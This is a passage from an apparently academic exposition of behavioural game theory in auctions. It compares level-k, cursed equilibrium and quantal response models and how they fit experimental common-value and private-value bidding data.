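| 3 | 3 | 5.55 | 0 to 4.99 | 3.50 | 2.68 to 3.49 |
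| 7 | 7 | 7.55 | 6.92 to 7.54 | 7.00 | 7.00 or more |
| 10 | 10 | 10.00 | 9.10 or more | 10.00 | 10.00 or more |

L2 has a range of best replies at a signal of 7 because he expects a rival with signal 6 to bid 6.91 and a rival with signal 7 to bid 7.55. The object is worth 7 in both cases, so he wants to beat the first and lose to the second, and any bid between theirs does both. With a signal of 0, he expects every rival to bid at least 5 and almost always more than the object is worth, so he gains nothing by winning and can bid anything below 5. With a signal of 10, he can safely bid the experiment's limit of a million dollars.

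L3's bid of 2.50 depends on the extra assumption that he expects L2 bidders with signals from 0 to 5 to spread their bids evenly between 0 and about 5. If he wins at a low price, each of those six signals is then about equally likely, and their average is 2.5. But L2 bidders can also best reply by bidding their signal, whatever it is. If L3 expected that, he would face equilibrium bids, and any bid at or above his own signal would be optimal. Level-k therefore gives a specific prediction for L3 only if the analyst also specifies how L2 chooses among equally profitable bids.

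### What first-price rules change

In a first-price auction, L1's best bid depends on how likely he thinks he is to win. Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Supplement to “Level-k Auctions”*, assume that random L1 expects each rival's bid in the Kagel–Levin auction to fall evenly between x − a and x + a, the lowest and highest signals that a rival could have. He maximises

(x − b) × [(b − x + a)/(2a)]^(N−1),

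and the answer is x − a/N. This equals the fully cursed first-price bid, apart from the usual negligible term. L1's bid therefore also rises with the number of rivals, as first-price bids did in the laboratory.

L2 does not underbid here. The best reply is x − a/2 whenever rivals all subtract the same amount, between 0 and a/2, from their signals. Suppose the rivals each bid 1 more. If the bidder only just wins, the strongest rival's signal must now be 1 lower, which reduces the object's expected value by 1/N. But he is also less likely to win at any given bid, so he saves less by bidding low, and his best profit margin shrinks by the same 1/N. The two effects cancel, so his best bid does not change.

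| Type | Second-price bid | First-price bid |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | x − 8 | x − 12 |
| Fully cursed | x | x − 4 |
| Random L1 | x | x − 4 |
| Random L2 and truthful L1 | x − 9.6 | x − 12 |
| Truthful L2 | x + 8.5 | x − 12 |

The table gives bids for six bidders and a = 24. Under first-price rules, random L1 is the only type above L0 that overbids, so level-k thinking can explain the winner's curse in these auctions only if many bidders are random L1.

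### Private values

With private values, every type above L0 bids its value in a second-price auction, as in equilibrium. In a first-price auction, level-k bids can differ from equilibrium bids, but they coincide in the design that most experiments use, where values are spread evenly between 0 and h. Random L1 expects rival bids to be spread evenly over the same range. With N bidders, his chance of winning with a bid of b is (b/h)^(N−1). If his value is x, he maximises (x−b)(b/h)^(N−1) by bidding x(N−1)/N, which is also the equilibrium bid. A truthful L0 bids his value, so his bids are spread in the same way and truthful L1 bids the same as random L1. L2 then expects equilibrium bids and replies with the equilibrium bid, so level-k cannot explain any of the overbidding in these experiments.

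Uneven values can break the tie. In one treatment of an experiment by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, two bidders have values of 0, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 12 and bid in whole numbers. The equilibrium bids are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Random L1 with a value of 12 thinks the rival is equally likely to bid any whole number from 0 to 12. He expects to gain 2.96 from a bid of 5, which wins with probability 5.5/13 if a tie counts as half a win, and 3.00 from a bid of 6. He therefore bids 6, which is 1 more than in equilibrium. He bids the equilibrium amount at every other value, and at every value in the second treatment. Truthful L1 overbids in the first treatment and underbids in the second. These differences are a small basis for an explanation of overbidding, and Crawford and Iriberri acknowledge that the design separates the types only weakly.

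### Choosing L0

These predictions all depend on how L0 is assumed to bid, though L0 may not exist. In the maximum-value auction with a signal of 0, L1 bids exactly 5 if L0 is random. If L0 bids r(x), any bid below 5 is a best reply for L1, and if "truthful" means that L0 bids its signal, any bid is. Crawford and Iriberri chose r(x) because even a naive bidder should realise that the other person's signal adds to the value. That is a sensible reading of the rules, but it assumes that L0 already understands something about the game.

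The range of random bids matters under first-price rules too. If random L1 in the Kagel–Levin auction expected bids to be spread evenly from 0 up to some high limit, he would bid x(N−1)/N. With six bidders and a signal of 100, he would bid 83.33, below the equilibrium bid of 88. With the supplement's narrower range, he would bid 96. The model explains first-price overbidding only if L1 expects random bids to be centred on his own signal. Under second-price rules, L1 bids r(x) whatever the range, as long as it includes r(x).

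Evidence for the random L0 comes mostly from games in which nobody has private information, such as guessing games. Camerer, Ho and Chong also used it to explain bets between people with different information, and Brandts and Holt found that a type much like random L1 describes most people's first moves in signalling games, where one player's action can reveal something to the other. The truthful L0 has support from experiments on communication, where a player can tell the truth. Other games need a different L0, and for hide-and-seek Crawford and Iriberri used one that responds to how the hiding places are labelled. They regard the choice of L0 as an empirical question, and argue that it is constrained because the mix of higher types changes little from game to game.

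Rasooly (2022), in *Going... going... wrong*, argues that auctions may have no natural L0. In a guessing game, a player can easily start by assuming that every number is equally likely. In a first-price auction, a random L0 sometimes bids more than the object is worth to him, and a truthful L0 never makes a profit, so it is unclear why a bidder would expect to face either one. An L0 who bids randomly between 0 and his own value avoids both problems, but the model then predicts that L1 underbids in ordinary first-price private-value auctions, whereas people overbid.

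### Tests of the auction predictions

Gneezy tested the cognitive hierarchy model in 2005 in simplified auctions with a known prize. Two people each chose a whole number from 1 to 10, and the lower number won. Under the first-price rule, the winner was paid in proportion to his own number. L1 expects a random opponent, so his best choice is 5. With an average of three steps of reasoning, the model predicts that nearly everyone will choose 3, 4 or 5. Of the 74 people who replied by e-mail, 48 percent chose one of these numbers. Another 27 percent chose 1 or 2, which no type above L0 should choose. When the numbers ran from 1 to 100, the model predicted a cluster just below 50, but the choices looked nothing like that. Some people may have chosen high numbers to raise the total prize, as one participant explained, so the game did not test beliefs alone.

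The model did better under the second-price rule, where the winner received the other person's number. Under that rule, L1 and every higher type choose 1, as in equilibrium. The model's advantage over equilibrium came from L0's random bids, so the result gives little support to the reasoning the model assigns to higher types.

Rasooly designed two private-value auctions to separate level-k from equilibrium as far as possible, preregistered the analysis, and ran the auctions with 84 Oxford students. Each auction had two bidders, with values spread evenly from 0 to 100. In one, both bidders paid their bids regardless of who won. Raising a bid by 1 adds 1/101 to L1's chance of winning, which is worth less than 1 even if his value is 100, so L1 always bids 0. The other was a first-price auction in which the computer cancelled each bid with probability one half. L1 again bids 0, which can win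 because the rival's bid may be cancelled. In both auctions L2 bids 1 and L3 bids 2, except at very low values, while equilibrium bids are much higher.

The students bid about 46 percent of their values on average in the first-price auction, compared with about 20 percent in equilibrium and almost nothing for L1 to L3. The root-mean-square error was 15.1 for equilibrium predictions and 21.3 for level-k predictions, even though Rasooly matched each bid to whichever of the three levels fitted it best. In the auction where everyone paid, the errors were 13.3 and 19.8. Replacing level-k with a cognitive hierarchy made almost no difference. When Rasooly allowed only bids in multiples of 5, the bids predicted by level-k rose about fivefold, but the students' first-price bids stayed at 46 percent of value.

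A bidder's level in the auctions also did not predict his level in a variant of the 11–20 game that the students played. In this game, each player asks for an amount of money between 11 and 20, receives it, and earns a bonus for asking for exactly one unit less than the opponent. The correlation between levels in this game and in the auctions was 0.00 for the first-price auction and −0.09 for the other. When Rasooly asked the students to explain their bids, about 55 percent described the bidding trade-off, and only two answers mentioned reasoning about the opponent's reasoning.

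These results weaken the main reason for preferring level-k to a model built for auctions alone, which is that L0 and the mix of types can be imported from other games. They don't test the prediction that random L1 neglects the value adjustment, because bidders with private values have no adjustment to make. Equilibrium was the more accurate of the two models, but the students' first-price bids were still more than twice as high as it predicted.

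## Quantal response: errors that depend on their cost

Cursed and level-k bidders hold mistaken beliefs but always choose the best bid given those beliefs. In quantal response equilibrium (QRE), bidders have correct beliefs but sometimes choose the wrong bid, and they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) traces the idea to experiments on perception. People asked which of two lights is brighter are rarely wrong when the difference is large, but do little better than guessing when it is tiny.

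### The logit rule

Most applications use the logit rule. If U(b|s) is the expected payoff of bid b to a bidder with signal s, he chooses b with probability

Pr(b|s) = exp(λU(b|s)) / Σ exp(λU(a|s)),

where the sum runs over every bid a that he could make. One bid is therefore exp(λd) times as likely as another that earns d less. With λ = 5, a bid that earns 10 cents more is about 1.6 times as likely, and a bid that earns a dollar more is about 148 times as likely. The number λ is the bidder's precision. At λ = 0 he picks at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to always choosing the best bid.

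Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so the rule predicts fewer mistakes at higher stakes. But Goeree and colleagues cite an experiment by Laury and Holt in which choices were no less variable when payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred, and suggest a rule based on payoff ratios for such cases.

### The equilibrium

In a game, each action's expected payoff depends on what the other players do, and they make errors too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined quantal response equilibrium (QRE) as a set of choice probabilities that is a fixed point. If every player calculates his expected payoffs from these probabilities and applies his response rule, the result is the same probabilities. They also showed that logit QRE approaches Nash equilibrium as the errors vanish.

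Goeree and colleagues analyse a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins 9 if both choose heads and 1 if both choose tails, and loses 1 if they differ. The other player wins 1 if they differ and loses 1 if they match. In Nash equilibrium, the matcher chooses heads half the time and the other player one time in six. With the logit rule, λ = 1 and correct beliefs about each other's probabilities, the matcher chooses heads about 76 percent of the time and the other player about 26 percent. Against someone who chooses heads 26 percent of the time, the matcher expects 1.62 from heads and 0.48 from tails, so the rule gives a 76 percent chance of heads. Against a matcher who chooses heads 76 percent of the time, the other player expects to lose 0.52 with heads and win 0.52 with tails, so the rule gives a 26 percent chance of heads.

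The basic model gives everyone the same λ. In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer let each player have his own λ and assume that everyone knows how λ varies across the population. A low λ can represent carelessness, confusion or lack of skill, and the model does not distinguish between them. A bidder with a high λ has to allow for the errors of others, so his best bid may be far from the Nash equilibrium bid.

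### Overbidding without a mistaken belief

Suppose that bidders in the maximum-value auction, where the object is worth the higher of two signals, can bid only whole dollars from 0 to 10, and that λ is 5.

A bidder with a signal of 3 faces a rival who bids his own signal. As before, every bid from 3 to 10 earns the bidder the same payoff. A bid of 2 earns 0.05 less, and a bid of 0 earns 0.41 less. The logit rule gives the eight best bids equal probability, and seven of them are above his signal. He bids below his signal 14 percent of the time, exactly his signal 11 percent, and above it 75 percent. Raising the precision λ removes only the low bids, so the share of bids above 3 rises toward seven-eighths.

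If the rival also bids this way, whatever his signal, winning against him can mean paying more than the object is worth, so a bid of 10 with a signal of 3 now loses 1.02 on average. Bidding 3 earns 0.18, but the best bid is 4, which earns 0.19. A modest overbid does best because a rival with a high signal sometimes bids too little, which lets the bidder win at a bargain price. If the bidder again makes logit errors, he bids above his signal 52 percent of the time, and his average bid falls from 5.8 to 3.6. Lower bids again reduce the expected loss from overbidding, so the next round of replies would be different. QRE consists of the bid probabilities at which these revisions stop.

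How much overbidding the model predicts depends partly on which bids the analyst includes. If bidders could bid up to 100, the first calculation would put 98 percent of bids above the signal, because there would be many more harmless high bids. The laboratory auction allowed bids up to a million dollars in one-cent steps. Camerer and colleagues grouped these into 50-cent intervals up to $12 and wider intervals above that. This grouping is reasonable, but it affects what the model predicts.

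At the opposite extreme, λ = 0, the rival bids at random. His bid doesn't depend on his signal, so winning is not bad news about the object's value. The best reply for a bidder with signal s is therefore to bid r(s), the object's average value given his own signal alone, which rises from 5 for a signal of 0 to 10 for a signal of 10. A bidder whose own λ is 0 would not make this reply, but would also bid at random.

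### Cheap mistakes in the Kagel–Levin auction

The same calculation can be done for the Kagel–Levin auction with six bidders and a = 24. Suppose five bid as in equilibrium and the sixth makes an error. The table gives his average loss per auction in dollars. Without the error he would earn about $0.48 per auction under second-price rules and $0.57 under first-price rules.

| Error in the bid | Second-price | First-price |
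|---|---|---|
| 8 too high | 0.003 | 1.34 |
| 2 too high | less than 0.001 | 0.08 |
| 2 too low | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 8 too low | 0.35 | 0.42 |

Under the second-price rule, a bidder who makes no value adjustment bids 8 too much, but this costs him only a third of a cent. When his overbid beats a rival with a higher signal, he pays the object's estimated value given that rival's signal. His own lower signal barely changes that estimate, so he roughly breaks even. He loses much only when others overbid as well. Small errors against equilibrium bidding should therefore be strongly skewed toward overbidding, as in the maximum-value auction.

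First-price rules remove this asymmetry because the winner pays every dollar he adds to his bid. If the other bidders bid at equilibrium, a bidder's errors would lean slightly downward, since bidding too low costs less than bidding too high by the same amount. Flat payoffs therefore can't explain the overbidding that Kagel and Levin observed in 1986. Quantal response alone could explain it only through bidders' reactions to one another's errors.

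### Noise is not a false belief

In the maximum-value auction, three different bidders can bid 5.55 with a signal of 3. A fully cursed bidder does so because he wrongly thinks his rival's bids are unrelated to the rival's signals. A Random L1 bidder does so because he wrongly expects his rival to bid at random. A precise bidder facing a rival with λ = 0 does so because that rival really does bid at random, so his belief and bid are both correct and the error is in the rival's choice.

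When λ is positive but finite, rivals' bids reveal less about their signals than in equilibrium, so the correct value adjustment is smaller. Camerer and colleagues say that such play includes some partially cursed behaviour. The bids do look partially cursed, but a QRE bidder, unlike a cursed bidder, draws the correct inference from rivals' noisy bids.

Under the logit rule, larger payoffs make a QRE bidder more accurate, but they don't change a cursed bidder's belief. A cursed bidder with high precision just follows that belief more closely. With private values, cursedness has no effect, but a noisy bidder still makes errors.

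People probably both choose noisily and hold mistaken beliefs. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2019) had people play versions of the coin game without feedback and state what they expected the other player to do. Actions became more frequent as their expected payoffs rose, as quantal response requires. But people in one role held beliefs about their opponents that were much too extreme, and people in the other role, for some beliefs, chose the less profitable action more than half the time. Friedman and Ward then calculated how people would have chosen if they had replied perfectly to their stated beliefs, and if they had replied noisily to correct beliefs. Neither calculation matched the actual choices well. Noise in choice mattered more in one role, and noise in beliefs in the other.

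### Joining beliefs to errors

Cursed equilibrium and level-k can't be estimated statistically without a model of noise. If a model predicts a bid of exactly 5.55, a single bid of 5.60 has zero probability and refutes it. Researchers usually keep the model's beliefs and replace the perfect reply with the logit rule. According to Camerer and colleagues, 37 of 61 papers that used level-k or cognitive hierarchy did this.

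For cursed equilibrium, they replace U(b|s) in the logit rule with

(1−χ)U(b|s) + χU^c(b|s).

Here U^c is the payoff as perceived by a fully cursed bidder, who values the object at r(s) regardless of what winning reveals. Setting χ = 0 gives ordinary QRE, so an analyst can test directly whether cursedness improves the fit.

In both models, Camerer and colleagues calculate the expected payoffs from the bids that people actually made, which avoids solving for the fixed point. If the model is right, bidders have correct beliefs about how often each bid occurs, and the observed bids are an unbiased estimate of those beliefs. The estimation therefore assumes, rather than tests, that those beliefs are correct.

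Level-k needs a different method because it assumes that bidders' beliefs are wrong. L1 expects uniformly random bids and responds to them with logit errors. L2 expects L1's noisy bids, and L3 expects L2's. The share of each type follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ, cut off after L3, and τ and the λs are estimated together. No value of τ turns this model into QRE, so comparing the two requires a test for non-nested models.

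Rogers and colleagues connect the approaches differently, through a truncated QRE in which players underestimate how precise the others are. The cognitive hierarchy model is a special case of this model.

### Can quantal response fit anything?

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, argued that a good fit may tell us nothing. Their argument concerns the general form of the theory, which has four relevant features:

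1. Each player adds a random shock to the expected payoff of every action and picks the action with the highest total. The theory requires the shocks to average zero but does not fix their distribution.
2. Once we know how the others play, the expected payoffs are fixed numbers, so each player faces an ordinary choice between options of known value.
3. For any such values, and any choice probabilities above zero, there are shocks averaging zero that produce exactly those probabilities.
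4. The analyst can choose these shocks separately for each player. Everyone is then responding to how the others actually behave, which is what a QRE requires.

Any behaviour in a single game is a QRE for some distribution of shocks, provided every action has some chance of being chosen. For example, a person might choose an option that pays 1 over an option that pays 2 in 90 percent of cases. This is consistent with QRE if the better option has no shock and the worse one has a shock of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The shocks average zero, and the worse option has the higher payoff, including the shock, exactly 90 percent of the time.

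QRE can still fit any behaviour if the shocks are only required to be independent across actions, or only required to have the same distribution for every action. Requiring both does restrict what it can fit. Logit QRE meets both requirements, because it follows from independent shocks with one particular distribution, so the result doesn't show that logit QRE can fit anything. Haile and colleagues say that the result is not a critique of the QRE idea itself. It shows that what a good fit proves depends on the assumptions about the shocks.

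The problem is more severe for inferring payoffs. If shocks this flexible can make any behaviour consistent with known payoffs, then an analyst who allows them cannot rule out any payoffs by observing behaviour. The analyst would learn nothing about what the players wanted from watching them play one game, however many times they played it.

Goeree and colleagues, responding to an earlier draft, proposed restricting the choice probabilities directly. In a regular QRE, every action has a positive probability, and probabilities change smoothly with payoffs. An action becomes more likely if its own payoff rises and the others stay the same. An action with a higher expected payoff is always more likely than one with a lower payoff, a condition called monotonicity. Monotonicity excludes a person who picks the worse option 90 percent of the time.

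In the coin game, these conditions allow only one-sixth of all possible outcomes. The matcher must choose heads more than half the time, and the other player must choose heads between one-sixth and half the time. If the matcher's prize for two heads rises, he must choose heads more often, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts no change in his behaviour. Experiments with games of this type have found this increase.

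Requiring QRE to be regular answers the claim that it can fit anything, but most of the restriction comes from monotonicity. *Empirical Equilibrium* (2018) shows that in a single game, any behaviour that satisfies monotonicity and gives every action some chance is a regular QRE. People may also violate monotonicity, choosing a poor option more often than a better one, if the shocks to the poor option vary much more than the shocks to the others. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence of this in 2005, but the choices that Friedman and Ward observed violate monotonicity given people's stated beliefs.

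*Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* (Friedman and Mauersberger, 2022) adds that regular QRE predicts so little in many games that analysts rarely use it. Logit QRE predicts much more, but its formula is somewhat arbitrary. The choice of formula matters most when payoffs are nearly equal. *The paradox of monotone structural QRE* (Velez and Brown, 2019) shows this with a game that resembles a second-price auction, in which one player has three actions that earn almost the same because the other player rarely errs. If that player chooses the actions 3, 35 and 62 percent of the time, from lowest payoff to highest, better actions are still chosen more often, as monotonicity requires. Yet no logit QRE of the game gives the middle action more than a third, whatever λ is. A poor logit fit in a common-value auction could therefore come from the formula, even if people do make costly mistakes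 less often.

The stronger tests compare behaviour across games. Haile and colleagues show that QRE makes testable predictions if the distribution of shocks stays the same when the payoffs change, and *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2016) uses this condition to develop a test that does not assume the logit formula. Many analysts have estimated a new λ for each version of a game, which relaxes much of this constraint. Camerer and colleagues instead estimated each person's λ from one set of auctions and used it to predict that person's bids in another.

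## The models fitted to the same common-value bids

Cursed equilibrium and level-k thinking can both explain overbidding, so the choice between them depends on how well each fits actual bids. Crawford and Iriberri fitted both models to three sets of common-value bids, with the same kind of random error in each model. Level-k fitted better in two second-price auctions, and cursed equilibrium fitted better in a first-price auction.

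### Three sets of early bids

Two of the three sets of bids come from the Kagel–Levin auction. Garvin and Kagel collected the first-price set from 51 people. The second-price set comes from 28 people in unpublished data that Kagel, Levin and Harstad mention in an appendix. The third set comes from 23 people in the Avery–Kagel second-price auction. None of these people counted as experienced.

Crawford and Iriberri used only each person's first five bids, 510 in all, because they wanted to study how people reason before they learn from one another. Five bids gave them more data than one, but the later bids may already reflect some learning, since people in most of these experiments saw everyone's bids and signals after each auction. The Avery–Kagel bidders had also already played seven practice auctions.

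In the Avery–Kagel auction, the object is worth the sum of two signals. A bidder with signal x bids 2x in equilibrium and x + 2.5 if fully cursed. Eyster and Rabin fitted a line to all 18 recorded auctions of the inexperienced group and got 2.95 + 1.00x, with standard errors of 0.20 and 0.079. The slope matches the prediction of full cursedness, and the intercept is slightly above the predicted 2.5. They also estimated the best reply to the bids people actually made. People with low signals bid more than this and people with high signals bid less, so best replies to rivals' errors cannot explain the pattern.

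Before fitting the models, Crawford and Iriberri changed 21 of the 510 bids: 11 in the first-price set, 4 in the Kagel–Levin second-price set and 6 in the Avery–Kagel set. These bids were too high or too low for a rational bidder to justify under any beliefs about rational rivals. They moved each one to the nearest justifiable bid so that a few extreme bids would not distort the estimates of λ, the precision with which people choose. The edits make both models look somewhat better than they are, because neither can explain such bids except as large errors.

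### A likelihood for a mixed population

The level-k model has six types: random L0, random L1, random L2, truthful L1, truthful L2, and an equilibrium type that expects others to bid as in equilibrium. The cursed model has a random bidder and 11 types with χ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The χ = 0 type is the same as the equilibrium type.

Each type other than the random bidder makes logit errors, based on the payoffs that it expects given its own beliefs about rivals. The analyst doesn't know anyone's type. He calculates how probable a person's five bids would be for each type by multiplying the probabilities of the separate bids, weights each result by the type's share of the population, π_k, and adds them up:

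Σ π_k × Pr(bid 1|k) × Pr(bid 2|k) × … × Pr(bid 5|k).

Five bids can leave a good deal of doubt about a person's type. Suppose 60 percent of people are random L1 and 40 percent are equilibrium bidders, and each of one person's five bids is 25 percent more probable under random L1. Together, his bids are then about three times as probable under random L1, which raises the chance that he is that type from 60 to 82 percent.

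The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over all bidders, and the estimated shares and precisions are those that maximise it. Crawford and Iriberri tried one λ for everybody, one for each type, and one for each person. With one for each person, each bidder can be estimated separately, and the type shares come from counting the bidders of each type. Likelihood-ratio tests strongly favoured a λ for each person, so they emphasise those estimates.

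### Which model fits better

| Bids | Level-k log-likelihood | Cursed log-likelihood | Level-k BIC | Cursed BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kagel–Levin first-price | −1,658.30 | −1,635.96 | −1,724.48 | −1,710.56 |
| Kagel–Levin second-price | −918.26 | −950.91 | −952.60 | −992.76 |
| Avery–Kagel second-price | −668.23 | −677.65 | −696.05 | −712.68 |

Numbers closer to zero indicate a better fit. The first-price gap of 22.34 means that the cursed model assigns a typical bid a probability about 9 percent higher than level-k does. Level-k assigns the higher probability in the other two auctions, by about 26 percent per bid in the Kagel–Levin second-price auction and about 9 percent in the Avery–Kagel auction.

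A model with more parameters can follow the data more closely even if it is no nearer the truth. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this by subtracting a penalty from the log-likelihood:

BIC = log-likelihood − ½ × (number of parameters) × log(number of bids).

In the first-price data, each model has 51 separate λs. Level-k has four more parameters for the type shares, and the cursed model has eleven more. The criterion ranks the models in the same order as the log-likelihood in all three data sets.

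The BIC values that Crawford and Iriberri report match a penalty calculated with base-10 logarithms. The criterion normally uses natural logarithms, which make the penalty 2.3 times as large. With that correction, the cursed model's first-price lead shrinks from 13.9 to 2.9, while level-k's leads in the other two data sets grow. Both models also now score better in all three data sets with one λ per type than with separate λs, which reverses the original preference. This is plausible, since one person's precision is hard to estimate from five bids. One first-price bidder has an estimated λ of 244 with a standard error of 1,656. With one λ per type, the corrected first-price scores are nearly equal, at −1,761.8 for level-k and −1,761.6 for the cursed model. Level-k still leads by about 22 points in the Kagel–Levin second-price auction and 6 in the Avery–Kagel auction.

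### The same people under two descriptions

The next table gives the estimated percentage of people of each type, with a separate λ for each person. Some types make identical predictions in some auctions, so the estimates combine them.

| Type | Kagel–Levin first-price | Kagel–Levin second-price | Avery–Kagel second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level-k model** | | | |
| Random L0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random L1 | 59 | 21 | 65 |
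| Random L2 | 4 | 21 | 9 |
| Truthful L1 | 18 | same as random L2 | same as random L2 |
| Truthful L2 | same as equilibrium | 32 | 22 |
| Equilibrium | 16 | 25 | 4 |
| **Cursed model** | | | |
| Random bidder | 6 | 18 | 13 |
| χ = 1 | 47 | 18 | 43 |
| χ from 0.1 to 0.9 | 27 | 46 | 39 |
| χ = 0 | 20 | 18 | 4 |

In their supplement, Crawford and Iriberri list both models' estimates for every bidder, and the two models sort bidders similarly. Of the 30 first-price bidders whom the level-k model classifies as random L1, 24 have χ = 1 in the cursed model. All eight equilibrium bidders have χ = 0. Across the three auctions, 42 of the 51 random L1 bidders have a χ of at least 0.8. The theory implies this overlap, because random L1 and fully cursed bidders make practically the same bids in all three auctions.

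In the Avery–Kagel auction, the equilibrium and truthful L2 types overlap. Only one of the 23 bidders counts as an equilibrium type, but five count as truthful L2. Truthful L2 is indifferent among many bids, and the equilibrium bid of 2x is always one of them. With a signal between 1.75 and 3.25, for example, any bid between 3.50 and 6.50 is a best reply to truthful L1. The cursed model gives the same five people χ values of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, so they are the bidders closest to equilibrium under either model.

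The two models differ more in how careful they imply people are. For the 24 first-price bidders who are both random L1 and fully cursed, λ is always higher under level-k, by a factor of between 3 and 24 and typically about 5. A random L1 bidder expects small errors to cost less than a fully cursed bidder does, so he must be more sensitive to cost to produce the same scatter of bids. An analyst therefore cannot use a λ estimated under one model in the other.

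These differences in expected cost can also change the type a person is estimated to be. Under first-price rules, truthful L1 has the same best bid as an equilibrium bidder, which is x − 12 with six bidders and a signal interval 24 wide. But truthful L1 expects rivals to bid their full signals, so he thinks he will seldom win and an overbid will cost him little. He expects a bid of x − 4, which a fully cursed bidder would choose, to cost him about $0.29, while an equilibrium bidder expects it to cost $1.34. When Crawford and Iriberri allowed only one λ per type, they classified 54 percent of the first-price bidders as truthful L1, with a λ of 1.21. At that λ, truthful L1 is only about 30 percent less likely to bid x − 4 than x − 12. The cursed model with one λ per type assigns a χ of 0.99 to 83 percent of the same people. One model thus explains most of the overbids as low-cost errors around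 an equilibrium bid, and the other as nearly complete neglect of the value adjustment, but they fit about equally well.

### People who bid more than their signals

The Kagel–Levin second-price results look different from the others, with random L1 falling to 21 percent and truthful L2 the largest group at 32 percent. Taken literally, this means nearly a third of beginners took two steps of reasoning, concluded that their rivals would bid very cautiously, and so bid more than their own signals.

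Crawford and Iriberri doubt this. They suspect that these people knew they would not have to pay their own bids but overlooked the risk that a high bid could win at a price above the object's value. People make a similar mistake in second-price auctions with private values, where beliefs about rivals do not matter. None of the level-k types makes this mistake, and truthful L2 happens to be the only one that bids above its signal.

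The cursed model cannot represent the nine truthful L2 bidders, because even a fully cursed bidder never bids more than his signal in this auction. It classifies five of them as random. One of these five has a λ of 181 (standard error 37) under level-k, so his bids were far from random.

Level-k's advantage in both second-price auctions depends heavily on the truthful types. Without them, its log-likelihood falls to −940.47 in the Kagel–Levin auction and −674.39 in the Avery–Kagel auction, which removes about two-thirds of its lead over the cursed model in each. The share of random bidders in the Kagel–Levin auction also rises from 0 to 18 percent, which Crawford and Iriberri regard as a probable sign that the model is wrong. Dropping the truthful types barely changes the first-price fit, where the cursed model's advantage comes mostly from bidders with intermediate values of χ, whom no level-k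 type describes as well.

Crawford and Iriberri did not fit QRE to any of these bids, and wrote in 2007 that they knew of no one who had applied it to common-value auctions. Their equilibrium type is not a substitute because bidders of that type, unlike bidders in QRE, make errors but expect their rivals to make none. The omission matters most under second-price rules, where overbidding costs little and noise could produce some of the high bids.

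The models are fitted to beginners' early bids, which suit level-k, a theory of first attempts, better than they suit cursed equilibrium. The cursed model's first-price result is therefore more impressive. The comparison cannot show which model would better describe the experienced bidders in Kagel and Levin's 1986 experiment.

### Six boxes of tokens

If χ or a person's level of reasoning is a stable trait, it should not change when the same people face a slightly different auction. Brocas, Carrillo and Castro (2010), in *The Nature of Information and Its Effect on Bidding Behavior*, tested this with 52 students at the California Institute of Technology. Pairs of students bid for a row of six boxes, each holding between 0 and 50 tokens, and the row was worth its total to the winner. The two students started from opposite ends, and each saw the contents of one box in the first round and one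 more in each later round, up to five in the fifth. They made a first-price bid in every round without learning the rival's earlier bids, and the computer paid them for one round chosen at random. Each student made 75 bids over 15 such matches.

The rounds differ in how much information is private. In round 1, neither student has seen the middle four boxes. In round 3, each has seen three boxes that the other has not. In round 5, both have seen the middle four. In equilibrium, a bidder bids the full value of the boxes both have seen and the average value of the boxes neither has seen, and bids cautiously only on the private part. Cursedness also distorts only the private part, so a single χ should produce the most overbidding in round 3.

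Brocas and colleagues estimated both models for all rounds together and for each round separately. They call their second model a cognitive hierarchy, but it is a level-k model because each type replies only to the type just below. This table gives their estimates by round.

| Round | Boxes that each bidder alone has seen | χ | Truthful L1 | Truthful L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0% | 63% |
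| 2 | 2 | 0.14 | 45% | 32% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.52 | 43% | 1% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.37 | 61% | 13% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0% | 86% |

The same people bid in every round, so neither their cursedness nor their depth of reasoning should have changed this much between rounds. Brocas and colleagues call the instability an important setback for both models. It appears to be worse for cursed equilibrium, based on their BIC values (lower is better). Letting χ vary by round improves the cursed model's BIC from 37,639 to 37,529. Letting the type shares vary slightly worsens level-k's BIC, from 31,387 to 31,450, although a likelihood-ratio test favors the varying shares.

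Part of the instability comes from mistakes unrelated to private information. In round 1, the average bid was 109 tokens, compared with 125 in equilibrium. The students bid as if the four unseen boxes held about 85 tokens, although they held 100 on average. Since cursed bidders never underbid in this auction, the estimate of χ for round 1 is 0, the lowest value allowed. The students may still have failed to understand what winning revealed, because another mistake may have hidden their cursedness. In the later rounds, they raised their bids by only about 0.9 tokens for each extra token in the boxes that both bidders had seen.

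Level-k's overall BIC is better than the cursed model's by more than 6,000 points, but the comparison is uneven because Brocas and colleagues gave all 52 students the same χ while letting level-k divide them into six types. They found that the cursed model matched the average bid well but missed the spread, while level-k matched the spread but missed the average in some rounds. When Crawford and Iriberri let χ vary between people, the gap between the models was far smaller, and level-k did not always fit better.

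The mix of types also differs between the two studies. Random L1 accounts for 59 percent of the Kagel–Levin first-price bidders but only 8 percent of the students, while truthful L1 accounts for 18 percent and 55 percent. The main reason may be how the analysts defined random bidding. Brocas and colleagues assumed that random L0 bids anywhere between 0 and 300 tokens, the full range of possible values. Random L1 then does best to bid half of what he thinks the boxes are worth. If he finds 25 tokens in the first box, he estimates the total at 150 and bids 75, far below the equilibrium bid of 125, whereas random L1 overbids in the Kagel–Levin auction.

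As a check that relied on neither model, Brocas and colleagues grouped the students by how far their average bids were from equilibrium in each round. In five of the six groups, all or nearly all members had the same level-k type, so the types reflect real differences between people. But the truthful L1 type includes 28 students from three groups, among them nine who earned the most and changed their approach from round to round.

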